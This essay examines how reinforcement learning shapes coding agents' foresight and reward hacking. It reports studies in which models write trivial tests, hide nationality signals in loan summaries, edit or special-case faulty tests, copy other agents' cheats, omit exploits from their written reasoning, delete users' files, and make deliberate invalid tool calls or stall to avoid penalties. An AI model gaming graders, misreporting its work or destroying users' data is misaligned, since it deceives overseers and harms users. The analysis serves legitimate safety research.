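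The small margin in favour of strict tests has to come from the judge. David Lindner, who worked on the experiment, told Filan (2025) in an interview that the team had not tried a judge that scored correctness alone, and that theirs probably had some bias toward fuller tests. Without that bias, weak and strict tests would earn the same reward, so the result would depend on which kind the model already tended to write. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write. MONA therefore removes the reward for weakening the tests, but strict tests earn more reward only if the overseer is reasonably good.

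The performance lost by using MONA is hard to measure in the test-writing task, because the lost reward was mostly for passing worthless tests. The loss is easier to measure in a second task, where a model summarised a loan application and then decided, from its summary alone, whether to accept it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the right answer 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality indicated it every time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training with MONA produced scores of about 0.4, while ordinary training produced higher scores because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

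The researchers were happy to lose that extra reward. In other tasks, MONA might lose a very good strategy that no overseer would recognise. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled top players but later turned out to be brilliant. Filan is less sure that MONA would have ruled out the move, since Lee thought hard about it and commentators came to see its point. Because of this possible loss, and because today's reward hacking does limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

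How much performance MONA loses depends on where the approval comes from. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how well an expert would do taking over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly maximises immediate reward plus this score does at least as well as the expert. If the score were instead a perfect estimate of the best achievable future reward, MONA would find the best policy for the original reward, but the score would also restore the incentive to exploit that reward's flaws.

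Similarly, the hidden signals came back in the loan task when the researchers based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary. Filan describes the risky case as one where an overseer can see that an action will lead to a high score but not that it will do so by bad means.

Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid game to test training with different horizons, meaning how many future steps of reward it counts. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. If blocking the camera takes ten extra moves, the agent loses 0.1 and gains 1, but training counts that gain only if the horizon is long enough. With good approval, an agent trained one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended, while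 an agent trained with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer training horizon to do the task at all. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which uses the team's released data, reports a reward hacking rate of 91.5% under ordinary training and zero under MONA with ideal approval.

### Learning that an action pays and working out why

The experiment can't establish that the model wrote trivial tests in order to make its next job easier. The model may only have learned a tendency to write simple tests and a tendency to write the shortest program that passes whatever tests it sees. Training connected the two by crediting the first step with the reward from the second. Farquhar and colleagues describe the planning as implicit in the training, which approximately solves the problem of choosing actions for their total reward.

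The details fit this reading fairly well. The model could not reason in writing, so any reasoning had to happen in its internal activations. Its tests also became narrow before they became trivial, as we would expect if training kept reinforcing whichever tests happened to be easier to pass. A model that had understood that trivial tests are easier to pass might have switched to them more suddenly, though a model that plans could also improve gradually.

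The loan task shows how closely two steps can adapt to each other. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model's summaries to a frozen copy of the original model and compared its decisions with those of the trained one. Early in ordinary training, the frozen copy did nearly as well with the summaries as the trained model. Later, the trained model did noticeably better, so it had learned to write summaries that it was especially good at reading. Training can produce this coordination between the steps without the model looking ahead when it writes the summary.

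As with the migration script, changing the consequences should help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose researchers told the test-writing model that someone else would write the program, and that its reward would depend only on the quality of its tests. If the model had worked out why weak tests raised its reward, it would no longer have a reason to write them. If it had learned only that they did, it would probably keep writing them.

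Rewarding an action can also strengthen the reasoning that led to it. Many agents reason in writing before they act. If an agent writes that deleting a database column would be irreversible, makes a backup for that reason, and later needs the backup, the update reinforces both the reasoning and the habit of making backups. On a new task, that habit may be useless, but asking what an action will lead to may still help. Training over many steps could reward planning in this way if the reasoning guides the action and the tasks differ enough that fixed habits fail. The test-writing experiment met neither condition, since it allowed no written reasoning and the same trick worked on nearly every problem.

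### When an episode is very long

In a two-step task, the first step's effect on the reward is easy to detect during training. But an episode of 100,000 tokens or more may contain hundreds of actions, so the final reward is a much noisier measure of the value of any one of them.

If programs pass strict tests 60% of the time and weak tests 95% of the time, about 10 episodes with each kind of test are enough for the difference to be twice its standard error. If an early choice in a long episode raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the same degree of certainty takes about 20,000 episodes with each choice. Real training needs somewhat fewer episodes because similar choices recur across tasks, but each update still has to separate the effect of one choice from everything else that varied.

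How training assigns credit to each step affects performance even over three attempts. Gehring and colleagues' smaller model solved 16.0% of the test problems when they estimated the return once per attempt, but only 13.7% when they estimated it at every token.

Foresight is especially valuable when the reward doesn't clearly show which choices led to success, because an agent that can work out in advance why a choice will help doesn't need thousands of trials to learn that it does. But the reward for using foresight on any one occasion is just as noisy as the reward for the choice itself. Training is therefore most likely to strengthen foresight that makes a large difference to success or helps in similar ways on many tasks.

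One such case is when an agent runs out of room for its history. Cursor has its coding model summarize its work and continue from the summary, and reports that this halves the error caused by shortening the history. A good summary keeps what the model will need later. The model could choose what to keep by predicting its next steps or by following a rule of thumb, such as always keeping file names and failed tests.

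### Whether local signals weaken the pressure to plan

Developers have started to add training signals that apply to particular steps. In an example from Cursor, an agent calls a tool that does not exist, reads the message "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of such a mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and moved the model's probabilities without the hint toward its probabilities with it. Suppose the model calls the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 2% of the time with it. The update moves the 30% toward 2%, for that turn only. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication.

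Training with these hints probably does little to weaken the pressure to plan, because Cursor also kept the reward for the whole episode. In the test-writing experiment, ordinary training also had a separate score for the first step, and the later reward outweighed it. Calling a missing tool is also an immediate mistake, which an agent can avoid without looking ahead. Hints could weaken the pressure more if they covered later consequences, such as a reminder that another program still writes to the old column. The model would then learn to act on what whoever wrote the hint had foreseen, much as it learns from an overseer's approval under MONA.

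*ExecCritic* goes further by giving test writing and code repair to separate agents. One agent reads a bug report and writes a test that must fail on the faulty code. The software then freezes the test, and a second agent gets up to five chances to revise its repair after seeing the test fail. The test-writing agent receives no reward if its test rejects the reference repair, and the full reward of 1 only if the test also separates correct from incorrect repairs without error. It gains nothing by making the test easy for the other agent to pass, which removes the incentive that spoiled the tests in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. Within each agent's episode, though, the final reward is still credited to every step.

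The two trained agents together fixed 72.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for the original model working without such tests. The quality of the feedback mattered, since tests written by the untrained model lowered the original model's score to 57.3%.

The repair agent's rewards provide a small test of whether later steps affect the first one. A repair that passed everything earned 1.5 on the first try and 1.0 after revision. A careful agent might succeed on the first try 68% of the time and a hasty one 50%, with both reaching 72% overall after revision. If first-try success also earned 1.0, both would average 0.72, ignoring the small rewards for partial success. With the 0.5 bonus, the careful agent would average 1.06 and the hasty one 0.97.

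When the researchers removed the bonus, the agent fixed 66.4% of problems on the first try, down from 68.3%, and 71.4% by the end, down from 72.6%. They suggest that without the bonus the agent tends to put off work until the feedback arrives. The differences are small, and each figure is an average of only three evaluation runs, but they are in the direction one would expect if credit from later steps shapes the first attempt. An agent could learn to put off work without expecting any particular error message, just because hasty first attempts had not lowered its reward.

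The bonus for a correct first attempt makes relying on later steps less worthwhile, but it may increase the pressure to predict what a repair will do. An agent has less need to foresee an error when it can wait for the error message, but with the bonus it gains from finding the mistake before the code is tested.

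## What models do when passing the tests and doing the task come apart

A coding agent that can predict what its repair will do still has to choose whether to aim for passing the tests or fixing the bug. On a well-made task, the same repair does both, so nobody can see which one the agent chose. The two results differ when a program passes the tests without solving the problem, or solves it but causes damage that no test detects.

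### What each view predicts

| Situation | A model that plans for a pass | A model with habits that earned passes in training | A model that plans for what the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong program would pass the tests | Submits it if a real solution looks less likely to pass | Submits it if the task resembles ones where this worked | Solves the problem or reports the faulty test |
| The model learns that cheating no longer pays | Stops cheating | Tends to carry on | Had no reason to cheat |
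| The easiest way to pass damages something else | Does the damage | Does the damage if that was usual in training | Looks for another way |

How a model behaves when cheating stops working is the best evidence of whether it plans. Damage outside the program is weaker evidence of planning, because a planner whose only goal is to pass the tests and a model acting only from habit could both cause it. It is better evidence of how far the model's goals extend. An artifact-focused model might also treat the written description, rather than the tests, as its specification. It then would not write code to satisfy a faulty test, but it would still ignore damage outside the program.

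Commercial models complicate the comparison because their developers also train them to follow instructions and be honest. When such a model does not cheat, the test rewards may have played no part.

### How many tasks accept a wrong program

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if some tasks allow one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for such shortcuts. A Claude model read each issue and its tests, then wrote patches meant to pass without solving the problem. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs, and counted a task as exploitable if any of these patches behaved differently from the fix on any input. Some differences are harmless, so the last column counts only differences on inputs that the issue describes.

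| Attacker | Exploitable tasks (%) | Exploitable on an input the issue describes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0 | 10.2 |

A model in training has no access to the reference fix, so the last row is closest to its situation. In that version, 31% of the passing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote as exploits matched the reference fix. Sonnet 5.5 may have memorized some of those fixes, but Rajan points out that for a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the real fix. A model that aims only to pass will therefore often do the task anyway, and when it does, we can't infer its aim from its success.

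Models also don't exploit every task that allows it. Rajan examined attempts that developers had kept as training examples because they passed the tests. Wrong fixes made up 6.9% of the 873 attempts checked in the SWE-smith dataset, 5.4% of 485 in R2E-Gym and 2.3% of 384 in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Language models made the final judgments, and no person checked them. With a second model's review, the SWE-smith rate would be 6.4% if both reviewers had to call a fix wrong and 10.5% if only one did.

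Some of these patches checked for the exact case in the test. Others look like ordinary mistakes, such as one that removed two security checks from a login service. Of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were incomplete or broke something that had worked. A model can write a patch like that without aiming at the tests, but training still rewards the patch.

Rajan checked DeepSWE 1.1, a benchmark that shares its name with the 2025 model, for exploitable tasks and for incorrect patches that passed the tests. A single round of attacks found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, while only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models were clearly wrong. Both counts are minimums because the audit could find only the faults that its attacks and extra inputs exposed.

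Developers try to remove exploitable tasks before training. For CodeMidas, Ye and colleagues had one agent search each environment for leftovers that would let it recover the deleted code without doing the work. Another agent judged four attempted solutions per task and compared its verdicts with the test results. They rejected tasks with confirmed leaks or faulty tests. On all three benchmarks they compared, a model trained on 3,000 of the remaining tasks did better than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. But such a filter depends on the agent doing the searching, and Rajan's stronger attacker found more than twice as many exploitable tasks as the weaker one.

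Rajan makes no claim about how training on exploitable tasks affects a model, and cites one controlled comparison in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 points. The average score could easily hide a change in how a model behaves when it can't find an honest solution.

### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that no correct program could pass. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In other tasks, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the written description, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass on these tasks counts as cheating.

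GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong value. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. In the table below, the contest problems and the repository tasks both had contradictory tests.

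| Change | GPT-5, before → after (%) | o3, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems: strict instructions replace loose ones | 92 → 1 | over 85 → 33 |
| Repository tasks: the model may hand the task back to a person | 54 → 9 | 49 → 12 |

Conflicting instructions can't fully explain the cheating. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated was only choosing which instruction to break. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues dropped the request to pass the tests.

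Handing a task back doesn't pass any tests, so if GPT-5 strongly preferred to pass them regardless of what the prompt asked for, the offer should have made little difference. The large drop fits better with a model that works out from the prompt what somebody wants. But a model can also use the prompt to predict how a grader will score its answer. Højmark and colleagues found that o3's honesty came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded, and a model like that might hand a task back because it expects a better grade. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed preference for passing tests than against a general concern with what graders reward.

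The models also differed in how they cheated. GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of workaround, each accounting for more than 14% of their cheating on the contradictory repository tasks, and some of these did not technically break a ban on editing the tests. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of cases. Zhong and colleagues then made the tests read-only, which reduced cheating especially in models like Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on editing them. A model choosing its actions to pass the tests should have tried another way, so Opus 4.1's cheating looks more like a habit than GPT-5's does. However, GPT-5 may just have had more habits.

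### A preference for passing or a habit from leaky environments

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that frontier models' attempts to obtain the answer instead of deriving it were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui interprets these attempts as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that leaked answers.

If a model plans how to pass the tests, we would expect its shortcuts to cluster on hard tasks. A risky shortcut is hardly worth trying when honest work succeeds 90% of the time, but it may be the best option left when honest work almost never succeeds.

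Training on leaky tasks would produce the same pattern without any such calculation, so we can't tell from difficulty alone which explanation is right. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task and only one passes, by cheating. Under GRPO, that attempt has an advantage of +2.65. If six honest attempts and one cheat pass out of eight on an easy task, the cheat has an advantage of only +0.38. Training would therefore strengthen cheating mainly on tasks where honest attempts fail, and the model could learn to associate cheating with signs of difficulty, such as a run of failed tests.

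The best evidence that a flawed reward can produce cheating comes from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues first fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on invented documents with facts about the testing environment. They then trained the models on hard contest problems for 500 steps of GRPO, using a grader with known flaws and prompts that didn't mention cheating. A stricter grader checked the same programs but didn't affect the reward.

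In all four models, the pass rate under the flawed grader rose above the rate under the strict one, and known exploits accounted for most of the difference. In another version, the prompt described the flaws. Forbidding the model to use them delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Training can thus produce behaviour that the prompt explicitly forbids, which is evidence against the idea that models trained this way simply take their goals from the prompt.

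The experiment is less informative about whether the models were planning. The four did not all settle on the same exploit, as one would expect if training had strengthened whatever each happened to try early. But planners could also differ, since they would have no strong reason to prefer one working exploit over another. The models' written reasoning doesn't help much either. According to a judge model, it hid or disguised the exploit in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for the other two, mostly by leaving it out. A model could leave the exploit out because it was acting from habit, without reasoning about it, or because it planned without writing the plan down.

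These exploits, like the trivial tests in Farquhar and colleagues' test-writing experiment, could have become common without any model working out why they earned reward. A better test would be to convince a trained model that the grader's flaws are gone and see whether it keeps cheating.

### When agents see others cheat

Vaid (2026) ran something close to this test in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showing agents another agent's cheat and what happened to it. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, most of them running the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Nearly all the agents worked on ImpossibleBench contest problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, a shared file listed programs that teammates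 had submitted, usually with a note saying whether each had been accepted or rejected. The models' weights never changed, so behavior could spread only through what the agents read.

Working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. The table gives results from several of the team experiments, which differed in other ways too.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 |
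| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34 |

Most agents followed a teammate who had just been penalised. This fits imitation better than calculation, because an agent that chose its program by predicting whether it would be accepted should not have done so. The agents could also run the visible tests themselves and see the cheat pass, which complicates this reading. But the decision in the file made a large difference, and it should have made none if agents were ignoring it because they cared only about those tests.

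Copying also depended on details that don't affect whether a cheat works. In one experiment, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats that the experimenters had written. When the file included a note that the test was faulty, copying by GPT-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, although the cheat would still have passed. Vaid suggests that cheats may spread because an accepted cheat looks like permission, because it shows the agent a method that works, or for both reasons.

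Imitation doesn't explain all the cheating, though. Among agents that saw six honest teammates fail and saw no cheating, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents whose file was empty. When agents working alone learned only that a program counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 with an empty file and no such statement. These agents had no example to copy and seem to have responded to information about what would succeed. They could have done so by predicting only the result of the next test run.

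The tendency mostly stayed within the conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. This fits a goal or habit triggered by the context better than a lasting preference.

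Hu and colleagues tested whether cheating would spread from the models they had trained to cheat. They gave fourteen other models examples of programs that the cheating models had written for different tasks and that had passed the grader. With ten examples, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's programs were confirmed cheats, compared with 40.9% of Qwen3-235B's and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the weaker models may have had low rates because they didn't understand the exploit. Opus 4.7's rate fell to 18.6% when the examples came from a different cheating model, whose exploit looked out of place in an ordinary program. Both exploits had passed the grader, so this difference again suggests that models adopt what looks normal more than they work out what would succeed.

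Vaid got very different results with a later Claude model, Claude Opus 5.5. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It clearly noticed the problem, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat. Its other training may well be the reason. If so, developers can largely train away a tendency to exploit graders, at least on problems like these.

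An incident at Google DeepMind is harder to explain by imitation alone. A report quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026) describes 100 agents working together on 71 open problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through a shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to DeepMind, some agents were reluctant at first and adopted the exploit because of competitive pressure. A mere imitator would have no reason to hesitate and then change course when rivals pulled ahead. However, this is an interpretation of one uncontrolled run.

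The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in other cases, the agents that picked up cheating from one another may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that training models to work with copies of themselves may teach them to copy their peers by default. If so, outcome rewards could have reinforced the habit of copying too.

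### Patches that pass but do harm or need more work

Models can also satisfy the tests without cheating and still leave a project worse off. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied patches by three coding tools from late 2024. SWE-bench checks a patch with only the test files that developers changed when fixing the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed.

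Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. They found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 to be certainly wrong. In 27.3% of the inspected patches, the main difference was that the patch changed more behaviour than the developers' fix did. They estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong.

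In one example, a faulty check in a mathematics library reported imaginary coordinates whenever a user created a point with automatic evaluation switched off, even if the coordinates were real. The developers corrected the check, but the tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. The false reports stopped and the tests passed, but the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates.

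A model might write this patch because it deliberately aims only to pass the tests, because it has a habit of silencing whatever raises an error, or because it has mistaken the cause of the error, and it would get the same reward in all three cases.

The evaluation organisation METR ran two studies of whether projects would accept patches that pass the tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks without seeing the tests and passed them 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one did not work properly. The staff estimated that each would take a person about 26 minutes to finish.

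METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, for a larger study. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged and approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its patches approved would therefore score 50%. On this scale, maintainers' approval averaged 24 points below the test results, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

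The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue. Only some of these reasons involve harmful effects of running the code. METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and that better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's rates are probably different. The problem remained in June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark based on maintainers' standards. This was the best result of any model, according to Hyrax (2026).

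On METR's 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests 60 times, GPT-5 61 times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 63 times, yet METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. So a model's skill at passing tests doesn't determine how it handles what the tests leave out, which also depends on other parts of its training.

Developers train separately for some parts of the task that tests don't check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to make GPT-5-Codex run tests repeatedly until they pass, and to make its code match human style and the preferences of people who review proposed changes.

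Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests from real projects often check for one specific change instead of accepting every valid way to solve the issue. A model may then get no reward for solving the problem differently, but full reward for guessing what the test checks. Such tasks put some pressure on a model to predict the grader, more than to predict what the user needs.

### Training agents not to destroy users' work

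A reviewer can reject a poor patch later, but a file that an agent deletes may be lost before anyone checks its work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt such actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task.

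To change this, OpenAI added a simulated user to reinforcement learning. The simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool to make the agent ask about conflicting edits before continuing. OpenAI (2025) had already included a section on data-destructive actions in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex.

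Test rewards don't penalize damage that no test detects, such as the locked customer table in the migration example. This is true by definition, so it doesn't need Codex's extra reward as evidence. OpenAI's observation shows that neither the text the models learned from nor the rest of their training had made them avoid side effects reliably enough.

Rewarding only passing tests may train an agent to undo users' edits. Suppose a user's edit conflicts with the agent's repair, and the tests pass 80% of the time if the agent undoes the edit but 60% of the time if it works around it. With test rewards alone, undoing the edit earns 0.80 on average and working around it earns 0.60, so training favours undoing it. A bonus of 0.3 for keeping the edit would raise the average for working around it to 0.90, and training would then favour keeping it. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its reward for keeping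 users' edits, but to work in such a case, the reward would have to outweigh what the agent gains by undoing the edit.

An agent working on a real project could also destroy a user's edits out of habit, without weighing the user's loss against a passing test. In ordinary training, an agent has the sandbox to itself, so an unexpected file change most likely came from one of its own commands, and undoing it is usually sensible. The observation that Codex models became more destructive when they encountered users' edits fits this explanation as well as it fits a plan to get past an obstacle.

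The new reward leaves the same uncertainty about the models it trains, because an agent could earn it either by predicting that the user will lose work or by learning never to undo edits it didn't make. Researchers could test which the agent learned by giving it a task that risks a kind of loss the simulated user never suffered during training. In the address migration, for instance, a colleague might have stored the only copy of some corrected addresses in a table that looks temporary. An agent that only learned to leave edited files alone might delete the table to save space, while one that predicts losses should first check whether anybody needs it.

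Some evidence suggests that the training did not carry over to every kind of loss. According to the technology site 0dev, OpenAI added more reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour after Codex deleted users' files while running the later GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also told the agent not to reuse certain system settings and strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions. These checks protect users whether or not the model correctly predicts what a command will do.

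## What changes when the reward comes from real use

OpenAI's simulated user can penalise only the kinds of loss its designers thought of. Real users run code on real data and may notice harm that nobody anticipated. A reward based on their reactions may penalise a migration script that locks the customer table, depending on what the developers measure and how long they wait.

### How far different rewards reach

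| Measure | When it arrives | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a program, or of the agent writing it, in a sandbox | By the end of the episode | Yes, for the agent's speed |
| Whether a user accepts a suggestion | Within seconds | Yes, for Cursor's autocomplete model |
| How a user reacts to an agent's edits, for instance by keeping them | Mostly within an hour | Yes, for Cursor's coding agent |
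| How many people click on a text | Over days or weeks | Yes, for a Meta model that writes ads, not code |
| Later incidents, sales or profit | Over weeks or months | Proposed |

Speed rewards are still measured in the sandbox, and they can favour programs that work badly in real use. On a toy database of fifty customers, a single command that moves every address at once will probably finish sooner than a script that works in batches. A reward for speed would then favour the single command, which locks the table when run on the real shop's database.

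The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a reward for the agent's own speed, not its program's. Cursor subtracts a penalty of

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent uses, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the penalty is x / (1 + x). Going from 1 unit of effort to 2 then costs 0.17, but going from 9 to 10 costs only 0.01, so the agent has a reason to be quick on easy requests and can take its time on hard ones. It learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once. But the same penalty puts a price on checking whether another program still reads the old column, and the agent gets nothing back for the check if the tests don't cover that program.

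### Whether a user accepts a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains it on these choices, with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

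0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by making no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Given the same number of opportunities, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the reduction was in suggestions they would have rejected.

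Jain presumes that the model has learned to estimate internally the chance that a user will accept a suggestion, or at least whether that chance exceeds 25%. If so, the model predicts how a person will respond and acts on the prediction. This may not require much foresight, though. Jain describes an older filter in GitHub Copilot that apparently did the same job with a simple statistical formula, which contained no model of what the code would do. The formula had eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the filter hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

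Acceptance is also a poor measure of what the code does, because the user usually presses Tab before running anything. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reconstruction of this kind of training, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if it is correct and the user spends 15 seconds checking it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance can favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore also began to optimise for how many accepted characters stay in the code, and its new model raised that number by 20%. For a Copilot feature that suggests edits, GitHub used reinforcement learning with a grader it designed instead of users' reactions.

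### How users react to an agent's edits

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, makes larger changes, so its users have more to react to. According to Jackson and colleagues, in each round of training Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and updates the model. Cursor then tests the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it if it hasn't got worse. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

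In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, this training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and lowered the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor has not said whether it rewards either measure directly. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says only that the company looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output.

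Cassano also says that Cursor can't create a model from scratch this way, because people wouldn't use a bad model and so wouldn't give it any feedback. His co-guest Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks runs the model during training, adds two limits. A model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times in simulation, but only once for a real request. A strange attempt also does more harm in real use, because it spoils somebody's work instead of just wasting some computing time. Training on real use therefore makes fairly small adjustments to a model that has already learned to program in simulated environments, and most of whatever planning Composer does probably comes from those earlier stages.

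One advantage of training on real sessions is that there is no fake environment for the model to recognise. According to Cassano, models sometimes recognise that an environment is fake and use tricks that earn a better reward there, though he gives no figures for how often this happens. However, training on real sessions adds a lot of software between the user's reaction and the reward.

### Actions that training never scores

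Composer learned to exploit two gaps in that software. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then began to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" that it would never receive a negative reward if it did this deliberately.

Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain the behaviour. Suppose that on a hard request, a real attempt scores +1 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. Its average score is

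0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Suppose that out of 1,000 such requests, the model makes a real attempt at 990 and happens to make a broken call on 10. The scores for the real attempts add up to −594, and the broken calls have no score. The update therefore makes real attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely, even though training has never rewarded one.

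On an easy request, where real attempts succeed 80% of the time, the average score is +0.6, and the same training makes broken calls rarer. The model would therefore end up breaking its calls mainly on tasks it was likely to fail, as Cursor reported. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it scores below the −0.6 average for real attempts on a hard request, so training makes it less likely.

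This calculation compares each score with zero. Under GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, the advantages of the attempts that weren't discarded would add up to zero, so they would not push the model toward broken calls. A group average can't provide this protection when training on real use, because each request yields only one attempt.

Composer also had no obvious way to figure out the trick. Cursor discarded the examples after the session ended, and a user's project was unlikely to contain any information about this. A model could in principle guess how its developers treat invalid data, but Jackson and colleagues quote no reasoning of that kind. The model had to respond to signs that a task was going badly, but it could have learned to do so without predicting failure, as with cheating on hard tasks.

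In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The proportion of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Asking questions is sometimes the right thing to do, so Cursor could not simply penalise it like a broken call. Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not. On an ambiguous request, users keep 40% of edits that the model makes at once and 80% of those it makes after asking. On a clear but difficult request, they keep 40% either way. The average scores are:

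| Request | Edit at once | Ask first, counting the later edit | Ask first, ignoring the later edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Clear but difficult | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

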